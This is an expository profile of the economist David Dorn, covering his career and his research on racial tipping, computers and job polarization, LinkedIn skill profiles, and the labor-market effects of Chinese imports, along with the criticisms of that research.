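# David Dorn: career, research and public views of a labor economist

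## Education, academic posts and honors

David Dorn (born 1979) is a Swiss labor economist and the UBS Foundation Professor of Globalization and Labor Markets at the University of Zurich. He studies how technology and international trade change jobs and incomes, mostly using American data. Economists know him for his research on computers and the decline of middle-paid jobs, on Chinese imports and American workers, and on very large "superstar" firms and labor's falling share of income. He wrote nearly all of this work with the MIT economist David Autor. Dorn has no connection with the American police captain of the same name.

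### Education and posts

Dorn lists the dates of his career in two curricula vitae, Dorn (2015) and Dorn (2023). He studied at the University of St. Gallen, with exchange terms at ESADE in Barcelona in 2002 and at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill in 2004. He earned master's degrees in economics and in international management in 2004. In 2005 and 2006 he attended the Swiss National Bank's program for doctoral students at Gerzensee.

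He then went to the United States while still working on his doctorate. He was a visiting scholar at the University of Chicago from January to August 2007, at MIT from September 2007 to August 2008, and at Boston University from September 2008 to February 2009. Fellowships from the Swiss National Science Foundation paid for his research at Chicago and MIT. St. Gallen awarded him the doctorate in 2009, after his year at MIT, and neither CV lists a postdoctoral post there. The MIT visit led to a partnership with Autor, from which most of Dorn's later work grew. Their first joint article came out in 2009.

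In September 2009 he became an assistant professor at CEMFI, a center for economics in Madrid. He spent the first half of 2013 as a visiting professor at Harvard, and CEMFI gave him tenure that October. The University of Zurich appointed him Professor of International Trade and Labor Markets in September 2014, and he kept his Madrid post, on leave, until 2016. He has held his current chair, named for the UBS Foundation, since 2019. In 2023 he visited the business school at the University of California, Berkeley. *About David Dorn*, a biography from the Berlin research institute RFBerlin, also lists a visiting professorship at the National University of Singapore. His February 2023 CV does not list it, so it probably came later.

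Dorn's first publications concern Switzerland. With the economist Alfonso Sousa-Poza, he looked for institutional reasons why so many older Swiss people work (2003), studied what leads people in Switzerland to retire early (2005), and compared "voluntary" with "involuntary" early retirement across countries (2010). He also wrote a book on early retirement, published in 2004. With Sousa-Poza, Justina Fischer and Gebhard Kirchgässner, he studied whether democracy or culture accounts for happiness (2007) and examined new Swiss evidence on life satisfaction and direct democracy, in which citizens vote on laws themselves (2008). In this work, as in his research on computers and trade, Dorn had to separate possible causes that occur together.

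### The thesis and racial tipping

Dorn's thesis, *Essays on inequality, spatial interaction, and the demand for skills* (2009), contains three essays. Two are about jobs. One links automation to the growth of low-paid service work, and the other shows that the workforce of shrinking occupations ages because young people avoid them. The third, which Dorn wrote alone and used when applying for academic posts, considers two possible reasons why white Americans leave racially mixed neighborhoods, prejudice and money.

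Dorn's *Price and Prejudice* (2008) starts from a model that Thomas Schelling published in 1971. Each white resident tolerates minority neighbors up to some personal limit. When the least tolerant resident leaves, the minority share rises and passes the limit of the next, who leaves too. A neighborhood can lose all its white residents this way even if most of them are only weakly prejudiced. Schelling left out house prices and residents' ability to foresee them, and Dorn added both. A white renter who expects the neighborhood to change faces only unwanted neighbors, while a white owner also stands to lose part of the house's value. Owners should therefore leave first, and neighborhoods with many owners should change faster.

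In Dorn's model, white residents gain a fixed benefit from living in the neighborhood while the minority share is at or below a limit, and lose the same amount when it is above. In every period, a fraction λ of residents has to move for private reasons. Sometimes residents get a warning that the newcomers may include twice the usual share of minorities. Dorn's example is a firm with a mostly minority workforce that is looking for a site nearby. If the warning comes true, the minority share is multiplied by 1 + λ. Residents who look ahead therefore start to leave before the share reaches the limit, at a tipping point equal to the limit divided by 1 + λ. If the limit is 22 percent and a tenth of residents move each period, the tipping point is 20 percent.

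Buyers from outside do not get the warning, so the price of a house reflects only the average risk, and an owner who has been warned can still sell at that price. Write *q* for the extra probability of tipping that residents know about, *L* for the loss on a house if it happens, and *c* for the cost of moving. Then:

- white owners leave if *c* < *q*(2*v* + *L*)
- white renters leave if *c* < *q* × 2*v*
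- minority owners leave if *c* < *q* × *L*
- minority renters always stay

Suppose that *v* is 10, *L* is 15 and *q* is 0.2. The three thresholds are then 7, 4 and 3, and at a moving cost of 5 only the white owners leave. White owners and white renters are equally prejudiced in this model, so they differ only financially. If there are enough owners, their departure alone pushes the minority share over the limit. White renters foresee this and leave too, so the expectation of tipping causes it.

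Dorn tested the idea on census tracts, areas of about 3,000 to 4,000 people. His data covered about 36,000 tracts in 104 metropolitan areas for the 1970s and about 40,000 in 114 for the 1990s. He relied on Card, Mas and Rothstein (2008) to locate the tipping points. Their paper, *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, found such points in most American cities, at minority shares between 5 and 20 percent. They searched each city and decade for the minority share at which white population growth broke most sharply. They used two thirds of the tracts to locate the break and the remaining third to measure its size, because doing both with the same data would make chance breaks look real. The average tipping point was 9 percent in 1970 and 14 percent in 1990.

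Around these points Dorn used a regression discontinuity, a comparison of places just above a threshold with places just below it. Such places should be alike in most other ways, so a sudden jump in the outcome points to the threshold itself. He let the size of the jump depend on *r*, the share of homes that tenants rent:

jump in white population growth = β₂ + β₃ × *r*

Dorn found a negative β₂ and a positive β₃ in all three decades, as expected if owners drive the process. On average, white population growth over a decade dropped by 9 to 11 percentage points at the tipping point. The drop was 15 to 18 points where only about 9 percent of homes were rented, and 0 to 4 points where close to 60 percent were. The number of owner-occupied homes fell by 6 to 8 percent, with no matching break in the number of rented homes.

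Surveys find the strongest racial prejudice among poorer and less educated whites, so if prejudice alone determined who left first, average income in a tipping neighborhood could rise. Instead, it fell by between 1 and 3 percent. In the 1990s, when census figures can be split by race, the share of better-off families among white residents also fell.

Dorn tested whether several other differences between owners and renters could explain the result. Richer people can better afford to move, but when he sorted tracts into five income groups in each decade, owner-heavy tracts still lost more white residents in 14 of the 15 groups. Parents may worry more about schools, and neighborhoods with many families with children did tip more strongly. The effect of ownership remained when he accounted for this, and when he accounted for location in the city. He conceded that owners and renters might still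 differ in their tastes.

The evidence on prices is the weakest part of the case. House values fell by only 1 to 2 percent on average at the tipping point, mostly too little to distinguish from chance. In tracts with a high share of homeowners, the fall was about 5 percent in the 1980s and 3 percent in the 1990s. That seems a small loss to move house over, although owners may have feared a larger one, and the census does not record what they expected. Dorn returned to the question in April 2026 with *Price and Prejudice* (Dorn, 2026), which uses a new model in which residents differ in their preferences and expectations, and extends the data to 2010. In this model, white owners are also less willing to move into a tipping neighborhood, while falling rents give white renters a reason to stay. The main results held. White owners left in larger numbers than white renters, and racial change was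 faster and house prices fell more in neighborhoods with more owners.

### Comparing local labor markets

In his studies of work, Dorn uses the commuting zone, a group of US counties within which most people both live and work. The research service of the US Department of Agriculture developed these zones in the 1980s by grouping counties using census data on journeys to work, according to USDA ERS's *Commuting Zones and Labor Market Areas*. There were 741 of them in 1990. County lines often follow politics more than the economy. If a factory closes in one county and most of its workers live in the next, county figures put the lost jobs in one place and the unemployed in another, while a commuting zone includes both.

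The comparison relies on zones having specialized in different industries long before the change under study. In an invented example, furniture factories employ 20 percent of workers in one zone and 2 percent in another. Cheap foreign furniture reaches the whole country at once, but the first zone has ten times the share of workers exposed to it. If employment then falls much further in the first zone, the imports are a likely reason. Economists call this a shift-share design. It measures a region's exposure to a national or global change by weighting that change by the region's earlier mix of industries. Dorn's thesis used an early, related method based on occupations instead of industries. Zones that had specialized in routine tasks, which follow explicit rules and can therefore be programmed, had faster growth in low-skill service jobs after 1980.

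This reason is likely but not proven, because furniture towns might have been declining anyway, or a slump in American demand for furniture might have cut both jobs and imports. Economists usually address this problem with an instrumental variable, a source of variation that changes the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. For example, comparing fish sales on days with high and low prices doesn't show how much less people buy when the price rises, because the price also rises when customers want more fish. Storms at sea cut the catch and raise the price without changing how much fish people want, so the change in sales on stormy days shows the effect of price. The method fails if storms also keep customers at home. No statistical test can fully settle whether an instrument affects the outcome only through the suspected cause, so readers of Dorn's later studies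 have to judge the argument for each instrument as well as the estimates.

Comparisons over decades also need stable categories, but the census keeps changing its own. If one occupation code in 1980 becomes two in 1990, a careless count shows a job disappearing. Dorn built a consistent set of occupation codes, named occ1990dd, that covers the censuses of 1980, 1990 and 2000 and the surveys of 2005 to 2008, with a less complete extension back to 1950. He offers these codes to the public in *Data Access Policy*, along with files on job tasks, the trade exposure of industries, patents and election results. Other researchers widely use such tables. A supplementary data collection on a website of the American science funder NSF includes his file that matches counties to commuting zones.

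### Collaborators, affiliations and public service

Dorn does most of his research in teams. Autor co-wrote every journal article on Dorn's list from 2013 to 2020, and Gordon Hanson, a specialist in international trade, co-wrote most of them.

| Co-authors | Subject | Year |
|---|---|---|
| David Autor | Ageing occupations; computers and low-skill service jobs | 2009, 2013 |
| Autor, Gordon Hanson | Chinese imports, local labor markets and marriage | 2013–2021 |
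| Autor, Hanson, Jae Song | Careers of workers in industries that compete with imports | 2014 |
| Autor, Hanson, Daron Acemoglu, Brendan Price | Information technology, imports and US employment | 2014, 2016 |
| Autor, Hanson, Kaveh Majlesi | Import competition and elections | 2020 |
| Autor, Hanson, Gary Pisano, Pian Shu | Foreign competition and US patents | 2020 |
| Autor, Lawrence Katz, Christina Patterson, John Van Reenen | Superstar firms and the labor share | 2017, 2020 |
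| Josef Zweimüller | Migration and work in Europe | 2021 |
| Peter Levell | Trade and inequality in Europe and the United States | 2021 |
| Florian Schoner, Moritz Seebacher, Lisa Simon, Ludger Woessmann | Skills on LinkedIn profiles and the gender skill gap | 2025 |

He belongs to several research networks, which circulate economists' papers before journals publish them. He joined the Institute for the Study of Labor (IZA) in Bonn as a Research Affiliate in October 2008 and became a Research Fellow in December 2011, according to IZA's *David Dorn*. He has been a fellow of CESifo in Munich since 2014. At the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR) in London, he is a fellow in international trade (since 2015), labor economics (since 2018, after four years as an affiliate) and political economy (since 2022). He joined the council of the European Economic Association in 2023, and CEPR still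 lists him as a council member. He sat on the editorial board of the *Review of Economic Studies* from 2015 to 2019.

The grants Dorn lists include one from the Russell Sage Foundation (2012–15) for work on how job losses affect risky behavior and elections, and a Swiss National Science Foundation starting grant (2015–21) for work on trade, innovation and labor markets. Another, from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2020–22), supported a project on outsourcing within the United States.

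At Zurich he directs "Equality of Opportunity", an eight-year research program that began in January 2021, according to the University of Zurich's *Equality of Opportunity*. Dorn started the program and leads it with the political scientist Silja Häusermann and the legal scholar Matthias Mahlmann. The economist Nir Jaimovich has also been a co-director. Its researchers come from economics, law, political science, sociology, history and philosophy. They study, among other questions, how Switzerland kept inequality roughly constant while it rose steeply in other Western economies, and whether retraining, tax reform or a universal basic income is the best response to job losses from automation. The program created around twenty positions for young researchers in its first two years, according to the University of Zurich's *URPP Equality of Opportunity*.

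In 2020 and 2021 Dorn was a member of the Swiss National Covid-19 Science Taskforce, which gave scientific advice during the pandemic. In April 2020 he, the economist Jan-Egbert Sturm and the task force wrote a brief on the costs of contact tracing, and in May he contributed to another on how to repay the government's new debt. In press quotations from that month, collected in the UBS Center's *Prof. David Dorn*, he warned that bankruptcies could destroy firms worth keeping and said that saving in a crisis is unwise because it harms the economy.

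### Awards and citation rankings

The Kiel Institute for the World Economy gave Dorn its Excellence Award in Global Economic Affairs in 2014. He was on the Highly Cited Researchers list from Web of Science, a citation database, every year from 2020 to 2022, and the UBS Center places him among the 100 most cited economists in the world over the last decade.

His best-known honor is the 2023 Hermann Heinrich Gossen Prize, worth 10,000 euros. The Verein für Socialpolitik, the association of German-speaking economists, awards it each year to an economist under 45 from the German-speaking countries. Zurich's profile of Dorn calls it a prize for the most accomplished economist in that group, but the association's criteria are narrower. The association intends the prize to make economics in the region more international, and it judges candidates mainly by their publications in internationally recognized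 journals. Riphahn (2023), in *Laudatory Speech to David Dorn*, also names citations as a measure.

According to the Verein für Socialpolitik's *Hermann-Heinrich-Gossen-Preis 2023* (2023), Dorn published two articles in 2013, within four years of his doctorate, that had each been cited more than 5,000 times by the time of the award. In explaining its choice, the association highlighted his research on China and on superstar firms, and also credited his refereeing for journals, his service on the Covid-19 task force and his newspaper articles. Riphahn, who chaired the association, also mentioned his research on the shrinking middle of the American job market. Two other members of the Zurich department had won the prize before him, Ernst Fehr in 1999 and Florian Scheuer in 2021.

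In October 2024, Dorn became a Fellow of the Econometric Society, an international body for economic theory, statistics and mathematics. Existing Fellows elect new ones, and 1,229 had been elected since 1931, including 42 in 2024 (Econometric Society, 2024).

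## Computers and the shrinking middle of the job market

Between 1980 and 2005, the best-paid and worst-paid tenths of American occupations each grew by 10 to 25 percent relative to total employment, while occupations in the lower middle and middle shrank. Economists call this job polarization. In the *American Economic Review* in 2013, Autor and Dorn offered an explanation that combines the falling price of computers with what people choose to buy. Their article, *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs and the Polarization of the US Labor Market*, grew out of the first essay in Dorn's thesis, and an earlier version, *The Growth of Low Skill Service Jobs* (2009), circulated as a working paper.

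### The model

Autor and Dorn divide work into three kinds of task. Routine tasks include bookkeeping and repetitive assembly. Abstract tasks, such as those of managers and scientists, require problem-solving and judgment. Manual tasks, such as cleaning or caring for the sick, need little formal training, but workers have to adapt to their surroundings and deal with people. In their model, highly educated workers do abstract work. Less-educated workers choose between routine jobs in the production of goods and manual jobs in services. These workers are equally good at manual work but differ in how productive they are at routine work.

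Computers then get steadily cheaper, and firms use more of them for routine tasks, so the pay of workers who do those tasks falls behind. Workers who do abstract tasks gain, because cheap routine work makes them more productive. For example, an engineer whose calculations take minutes instead of days can finish more designs. Less-educated workers move into services, starting with those who were least productive at routine tasks.

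This accounts for more service jobs but not for better pay in them, since an influx of workers would normally push wages down. For service wages to rise, people who can now buy goods cheaply must also want more restaurant meals, cleaning and care, and must not accept extra goods as a close substitute. Economists measure this willingness to substitute with an elasticity, σ. If services become 1 percent dearer relative to goods, consumers cut their purchases of services relative to goods by σ percent. With the number of service workers fixed, and once computers do nearly all routine work, the model gives

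abstract pay ÷ service pay ∝ *Y*^(1 − 1/σ)

where *Y* is the output of goods. Suppose that output quadruples. If σ is 1, abstract pay and service pay both quadruple in terms of goods. If σ is 2, abstract pay still quadruples but service pay only doubles. Service workers therefore gain in both cases, but they keep up with professionals only if σ is 1 or less.

Service pay can keep ahead of routine pay more easily. In the long run, all less-educated workers move to services if 1/σ > (β − μ)/β. Here β is the weight of routine work in producing goods, and μ measures how easily computers replace routine workers, with 1 meaning they are perfect substitutes. If β is 0.5 and μ is 0.25, the condition holds for any σ below 2.

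Services such as haircuts have to be provided where the customer is, while goods can be shipped, so the model also makes predictions about individual places. Places that start with more routine work should adopt more computers, move more of their less-educated workers into services, see faster wage growth at the top and bottom than in the middle, and attract more highly educated workers.

### Measuring routine work

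To test these predictions, Autor and Dorn needed to know how routine each occupation was. They used task scores based on the US Department of Labor's 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had matched to census occupations in 2003. Their index of routine task intensity (RTI) is

RTI = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract)

Two invented occupations, scored from 0 to 10, show how it works:

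| Occupation | Routine | Manual | Abstract | RTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice clerk | 8 | 1 | 2 | ln 8 − ln 1 − ln 2 = 1.39 |
| Care aide | 2 | 5 | 1 | ln 2 − ln 5 − ln 1 = −0.92 |

The index reflects the balance of tasks, not their amount. An occupation that scored 4, 1 and 1 would also get 1.39, even though it involves half as much routine work as the clerk's job.

Autor and Dorn then ranked occupations by RTI and counted as routine the highest-ranked ones that together made up a third of 1980 employment. A commuting zone's routine employment share is the fraction of its workers in these occupations.

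A zone's routine share in 1980 could partly reflect a passing boom or slump that also affected its later growth. Autor and Dorn therefore used an instrument based on the zone's industries in 1950, long before offices had personal computers. They multiplied each industry's share of the zone's employment in 1950 by the routine share of that industry's jobs in other states, and added up the results. Suppose 30 percent of a zone's workers were in insurance and 70 percent were in farming. If half of insurance jobs and a tenth of farming jobs in other states were routine, the zone's predicted routine share would be 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 22 percent. The instrument would fail if, for instance, old insurance towns grew rich for some other reason and their residents then hired more cleaners.

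### What happened in routine-heavy places

The study uses the census and the American Community Survey to cover 722 commuting zones on the US mainland from 1980 to 2005. Autor and Dorn use "service occupations" to mean jobs that involve helping or caring for people, such as those of waiters, guards, cleaners and home health aides, not the whole service sector. These occupations' share of all hours worked rose by 30 percent over the period, after three decades of being flat or falling. Among workers with no more than a high school education, it rose by more than half. When Autor and Dorn held service employment at its 1980 level in a hypothetical calculation, most of the growth at the bottom of the job market disappeared.

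Autor and Dorn found all four predicted effects when they compared zones. Zones that had specialized in routine work adopted information technology faster, and more of their low-skilled workers moved into services. Earnings there grew at both ends of the distribution, and skilled workers moved in. Autor and Dorn also considered rival explanations, including offshoring, immigration and an ageing population, and found that none could replace routine work as the explanation.

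### Occupations that grow old

The second thesis essay, *This Job is "Getting Old"* (2009), examines the same change through workers' ages. Autor and Dorn reasoned that people build up skills specific to their occupation, so older workers lose more by leaving it than younger ones do. When an occupation declines, older workers tend to stay, young people avoid it, and firms hire fewer beginners, so the average age of its workforce should rise.

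Autor and Dorn tested this on 330 occupations. The average age of American workers rose by 3.3 years between 1980 and 2005, as the baby boomers aged. For each percentage point of total employment that an occupation lost, the average age of its workers rose by a further 0.78 years, and the share aged 16 to 29 fell by 2.7 points. The average age also rose by about half a year more in occupations one standard deviation more routine than average, measured by a simpler index that compares only routine with manual tasks.

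The article also estimates where the jobs went, by age and education. The average zone had a routine share of 33 percent in 1980, and zones at the 80th and 20th percentiles differed by 10 points. The table shows what a routine share 10 points higher meant per decade, in percentage points of each group's employment. "College" means at least one year of college.

| Group | Routine jobs | Better-paid nonroutine jobs | Low-paid nonroutine jobs |
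|---|---|---|---|
| College, 16–29 | −1.8 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| College, 30–54 | −1.1 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| College, 55–64 | −1.2 | −0.3 | +1.5 |
| No college, 16–29 | −4.6 | +0.4 | +4.2 |
| No college, 30–54 | −2.8 | −0.9 | +3.7 |
| No college, 55–64 | −2.3 | −1.9 | +4.2 |

Young people with some college education were the only group that shifted mostly into better-paid jobs. Among workers without college, the jobs that replaced routine work were almost all low-paid, and the older workers in this group also became less likely to hold better-paid jobs. These figures compare the same age groups at different dates rather than following individuals, so they cannot show whether a bookkeeper became a cleaner or retired while a newcomer took a cleaning job.

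### Does polarization explain inequality?

In a *New York Times* essay of August 2013, Autor and Dorn wrote that the split in job opportunities had "contributed to the historic rise in income inequality." Later that year, *Don't Blame the Robots*, by three economists at Washington think tanks (Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt 2013), objected to this kind of claim. It pointed out that high-wage occupations had been growing for decades, from 20.9 percent of employment in 1959 to 25.2 percent in 1979 and 34.0 percent in 2007. Yet wages grew quickly for nearly everyone until the 1970s and became much more unequal only afterwards. Schmitt argued in a summary for the Center for Economic and Policy Research that an unchanged trend in occupations could hardly explain this change in wages.

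The trend did change somewhat, though. In the same table, high-wage occupations gained 1.5 points in the 1960s, 2.8 in the 1970s and 4.1 in the 1980s, when inequality began to rise. The 2000s are a bigger problem for Autor and Dorn's explanation. Low-paid occupations grew quickly in those years, but wages fell for the lowest-paid tenth of workers, as Mishel noted in the Economic Policy Institute's *Broadening Agreement That Job Polarization Wasn't Present in the United States*. If demand for services had driven the growth, those wages should have risen.

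Mishel took those wage figures from a later paper by Autor and read the paper as a concession. But Autor took a narrower position, writing in 2015 that computers had contributed strongly to polarization in employment, but that he would expect wages to polarize too only when labor markets are tight. This fits the 2013 model, in which displaced workers push service wages down while demand pushes them up. It also means that growth in the number of low-paid jobs is by itself weak evidence of what those jobs will pay.

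Jennifer Hunt of Rutgers University and Ryan Nunn of the Brookings Institution questioned whether employment was polarizing in *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?* (2019). Most studies, including Dorn's, rank occupations by average pay and count the workers in each. Hunt and Nunn argued that an occupation's average pay is a poor guide to what individuals earn. They found that 86 percent of the rise in wage inequality from 1973 to 2018 took place within detailed occupations. In 1983, only three of 330 occupations had an average wage as low as that of the worst-paid tenth of workers.

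Hunt and Nunn sorted individual workers into four wage groups with fixed limits, adjusted for inflation. The middle groups shrank, as in the earlier studies, and the top group grew strongly, but the bottom group shrank slightly instead of growing. With fixed limits, general wage growth lifts people out of the bottom group even if the gaps between workers stay the same, so they also measured wages against the median. Wages above the median moved further away from it for most of the period, while wages below it hardly moved in comparison.

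Hunt and Nunn also dispute the timing. The Census Bureau redefined its occupation codes in 2000, and they concluded that this change had created the apparent growth of low-wage occupations before then. By their count, the share of these occupations trended upward only from 2002 to 2012, too late for the spread of computers to be the cause. They found the same for the service occupations alone, which Autor and Dorn had studied. A 2011 reassessment by Lefter and Sand, *Job Polarization in the U.S.*, had already cast doubt on polarization in the 1980s and 1990s. Hunt and Nunn published their work as a journal article in 2022, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's page on the paper.

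However, rising education may hide part of the change. Autor observed in 2019 that a growing share of workers without college are in low-wage occupations, and Hunt and Nunn accept this. Suppose the number of workers without college in a town falls from 60 to 40, while the share of them in low-wage occupations rises from 20 to 28 percent. The number in low-wage occupations falls from 12 to about 11, even though the prospects of a person without college have worsened. This matters for the 2013 study because its main results on service jobs concern workers without college.

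The problem with the codes also affects the comparison between commuting zones less than it affects the national trend. A change in codes affects all zones in the same year, and Autor and Dorn's method removes changes common to all of them. The comparison could still mislead if recoding moved more jobs into services in routine-heavy zones than elsewhere. Overall, the evidence that less-educated workers in routine-heavy places moved into services is stronger than the evidence that this movement caused the national rise in wage inequality.

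### Measuring skills worker by worker

Dorn's more recent work studies individual workers rather than occupations. In *Multidimensional Skills on LinkedIn Profiles* (2025), Dorn, Florian Schoner, Moritz Seebacher, Lisa Simon and Ludger Woessmann studied the skills listed on 8.85 million public LinkedIn profiles of American college graduates who had jobs in 2019.

The average profile lists 20 skills, and the sample contains 1.8 million different entries. An algorithm grouped entries that often appear on the same profiles into 48 clusters. A cluster counted as "specific" (legal research, for example) if its skills were concentrated in few occupations, and as "managerial" (project management, for example) if top executives listed it unusually often. The rest are general skills, such as using Microsoft Office.

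Graduates aged 23 and 24 list 14.6 skills on average, and those aged 49 and 50 list 22.3. The number rises quickly at first and then levels off, much as earnings do over a career. Managerial skills grow from a tenth of the total to more than a quarter. Since all the profiles date from one year, Dorn and colleagues cannot rule out that older generations describe themselves differently. *Navigating the skill diversity frontier* (2026), a study of about 2.4 million American workers on LinkedIn, found similar patterns, but it also relies on self-reported skills.

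LinkedIn does not record pay, so the data company Revelio Labs estimated each person's salary, mainly from job title, employer and location. Each additional skill is associated with about 0.7 percent higher estimated pay, and specific and managerial skills are associated with better-paid jobs than general skills are. In the most flexible statistical models, skills account for 29.7 percent of the variation in estimated pay, compared with 23.4 percent for detailed measures of education and experience. Together, they account for 36.3 percent. Within occupations, where Hunt and Nunn found most of the rise in inequality, skills account for only 13 percent. The salary estimates largely leave out differences between people in the same job, so the data can show who holds better-paid jobs but not who earns more than others in the same job.

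Women and men start with nearly the same number of skills. Men list 0.5 more at ages 23 to 26 and 3.1 more at ages 43 and 44, after which the gap stays about the same. The authors considered several explanations:

- **Exaggeration by men.** An extra skill goes with about the same increase in estimated pay for men as for women, which would be unlikely if employers thought men's claims less reliable.
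- **Outdated profiles.** The gap is just as large among people who changed employer in the previous two years and so had recently updated their profiles.
- **Different occupations.** The occupations in which people start their careers explain the small gap up to age 28, but not most of the later one.

The researchers think motherhood is the most likely cause, because women who work fewer hours have less chance to learn on the job. In a simple calculation, mothers' reduced hours were enough to account for the whole difference in how fast women and men gain skills. This shows that reduced hours could explain the difference, but not that they do, because the profiles do not follow the same women before and after they have children. Differences in listed skills account for 60 percent of the gender gap in estimated pay, much more than education and experience do.

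## Chinese imports and American workers

Between 1991 and 2007, the share of working-age Americans with manufacturing jobs fell by a third, from 12.6 to 8.4 percent. Over the same years, annual imports from China grew from $26 billion to $330 billion, while American exports to China reached only $57 billion. Many economists expected little lasting harm because they thought people who lost factory jobs would find work in other industries or towns. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson tested this expectation by comparing 722 commuting zones.

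### Measuring a zone's exposure

No statistics show which town loses a sale when a Chinese table arrives at an American port, so the three economists estimated it from employment. They took the growth in US imports from China in each industry and divided it among zones according to their share of the industry's American workers. They then added up each zone's amounts and divided by its total employment:

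exposure of zone *i* = Σⱼ (*L*ᵢⱼ ÷ *L*ⱼ) × Δ*M*ⱼ ÷ *L*ᵢ

Here *L*ᵢⱼ is the zone's employment in industry *j*, *L*ⱼ is the industry's national employment, Δ*M*ⱼ is the growth in imports of the industry's products, and *L*ᵢ is the zone's total employment. In this shift-share design, the shifts are import growth and the shares come from local employment.

Take two invented zones, A and B, with 10,000 workers each:

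| Industry | US workers | Import growth | Workers in A | A's part | Workers in B | B's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 100,000 | $2 billion | 1,000 | $20 million | 500 | $10 million |
| Machinery | 200,000 | $400 million | 500 | $1 million | 1,000 | $2 million |

Zone A's exposure is $21 million divided by 10,000, or $2,100 per worker, and zone B's is $1,200. Both have 15 percent of their workers in manufacturing, but A makes more of the goods that China sells. In the real data, the size of a zone's manufacturing sector explains less than a quarter of the variation in exposure. Autor and his co-authors controlled for it, so their estimates mostly compare zones that, like A and B, have manufacturing sectors of similar size but make different goods. Exposure in the median zone rose by $890 per worker in the 1990s, and at a rate of $2,110 per decade from 2000 to 2007.

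### Why Chinese sales to other countries matter

Rising American demand increases both imports and factory jobs, so a simple comparison of the two would understate the harm from Chinese competition. The instrument replaces US imports with Chinese exports to Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. If China sells more furniture in Spain, Japan and the United States at once, it is probably because Chinese factories have become cheaper or better. The instrument also uses each zone's employment from ten years earlier, in case firms had already adjusted to the competition they expected.

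This reasoning fails if demand rises in all these countries at the same time, as it might for building materials in a housing boom. The estimates would then probably be too small. Leaving out steel, flat glass and cement hardly changed the main result, and leaving out computers made it somewhat larger.

Two other possibilities are more serious because they would make imports a symptom of American decline. American furniture makers might have become less competitive, so that buyers at home and in Europe turned to China. Or automation might have weakened labor-intensive industries in every rich country, making room for Chinese goods. Autor and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out either, but noted that productivity in Chinese manufacturing grew by about 8 percent a year from 1998 to 2007, roughly twice the American rate. They also checked whether the zones later hit hardest by Chinese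 imports had already been losing factory jobs. These zones did better than others in the 1970s, and there was no clear difference in the 1980s. This is evidence against a long-running decline, but it doesn't rule out one that began at the same time as the imports.

### Jobs, wages and benefits

The table shows the estimated effect of an extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade. Employment figures are in percentage points of the working-age population.

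| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing employment | −0.60 |
| Other employment | −0.18 (not clearly different from zero) |
| Unemployment | +0.22 |
| Outside the labor force | +0.55 |
| Average weekly wage | −0.76 percent |
| Annual government benefits per resident | +$58 |
| Annual wage and salary income per working-age adult | −$549 |

Other local employers did not absorb the people who lost factory jobs, and most of the fall in employment came from people leaving the labor force rather than becoming unemployed. Employment fell by 1.11 percentage points among people who had not attended college and by 0.42 percentage points among those who had. Autor and colleagues found no reliable evidence that people moved away, but this estimate is imprecise.

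Wages fell outside manufacturing but not within it. One possible reason is that factories kept their most productive workers, which would raise the average manufacturing wage. Pay elsewhere would fall as former factory workers looked for other jobs and families had less to spend on local services.

Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for people who lose jobs to imports, accounted for only 23 cents of the $58 in extra benefits. Disability insurance accounted for more than $8, and most people who receive it keep it until they retire or die.

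*Shift-Share Designs* (2019), by Rodrigo Adão, Michal Kolesár and Eduardo Morales, challenged the statistical precision of these results. Two furniture towns in different states are both affected by whatever else happens to the furniture industry, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. The three economists gave industries random, made-up shocks and looked for effects on real local labor markets. Standard tests, which should find a false effect 5 percent of the time, found one in up to 55 percent of trials. The correction they propose widens the margins of error but leaves the estimates unchanged. The 2013 estimate for manufacturing jobs was six times its standard error and the one for wages three times, so the jobs result would remain statistically significant with much wider margins than the wage result could.

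Kirill Borusyak, Peter Hull and Xavier Jaravel argued in 2022 that such a comparison can show cause and effect even if zones did not acquire their industries at random, as long as import growth is unrelated to other shocks to the same industries. They recommended checking whether import growth is correlated with outcomes from before it happened. Autor, Dorn and colleagues wrote in *Places versus people* (2025) that the China studies pass such checks in the large majority of cases.

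### From regions to the nation

*The China Syndrome* also estimates a national loss of 1.53 million manufacturing jobs to Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007, or 21 percent of the decline in manufacturing's share of the working-age population. Autor, Dorn and Hanson calculated this by multiplying their regional result by the roughly half of import growth that they could attribute to changes in China.

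The calculation assumes that a zone with no exposure lost nothing, which comparing zones cannot verify. If imports cut employment by 3 percent in one zone and 1 percent in another, but cheap Chinese parts raise it by 2 percent everywhere, employment falls by 1 percent in the first zone and rises by 1 percent in the second. The difference is still 2 points, but if the zones are equally large, there is no national loss. A negative effect common to all zones could instead make the national loss larger than calculated. Zones also affect each other, for example when people in a struggling town buy less from a neighboring one.

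Exports may offset some of the losses from imports. When Autor and colleagues subtracted US exports to China from imports, the effect on manufacturing employment shrank from −0.60 to −0.45 points. Subtracting imported parts and materials instead gave −0.49. With this second adjustment, the fall in wages outside manufacturing was no longer statistically significant.

Robert Feenstra and co-authors concluded in a 2019 study that globalization had, on balance, added manufacturing jobs in the United States in the 2000s. Autor and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with the steep fall in manufacturing employment in those years. This objection is not decisive, because automation could have cut jobs while trade as a whole added some. Evidence from other countries does show that exports matter. Germany and Switzerland, which sold much more to China, lost fewer jobs than the United States and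 Britain did.

Several studies of prices have found that Chinese imports also made goods cheaper for consumers across the country. The 2013 article estimated some of the losses to set against this gain, but did not measure the gain itself. It estimated that unwanted joblessness cost $87 to $137 per American, and that the taxes needed for the extra benefits cost the economy another $22 to $44. These losses should fade as the affected workers retire, while the gains from trade should last.

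### Careers, families and elections

Data on zones cannot show what happened to individual workers. For *Trade Adjustment* (2014), Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Jae Song followed workers through Social Security records from 1992 to 2007. They compared manufacturing workers at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure to Chinese imports. Over the whole period, the more exposed workers earned less in total, and the gap equaled 46 percent of their initial annual pay. They changed employers and industries more often, but were less likely to take jobs in other regions.

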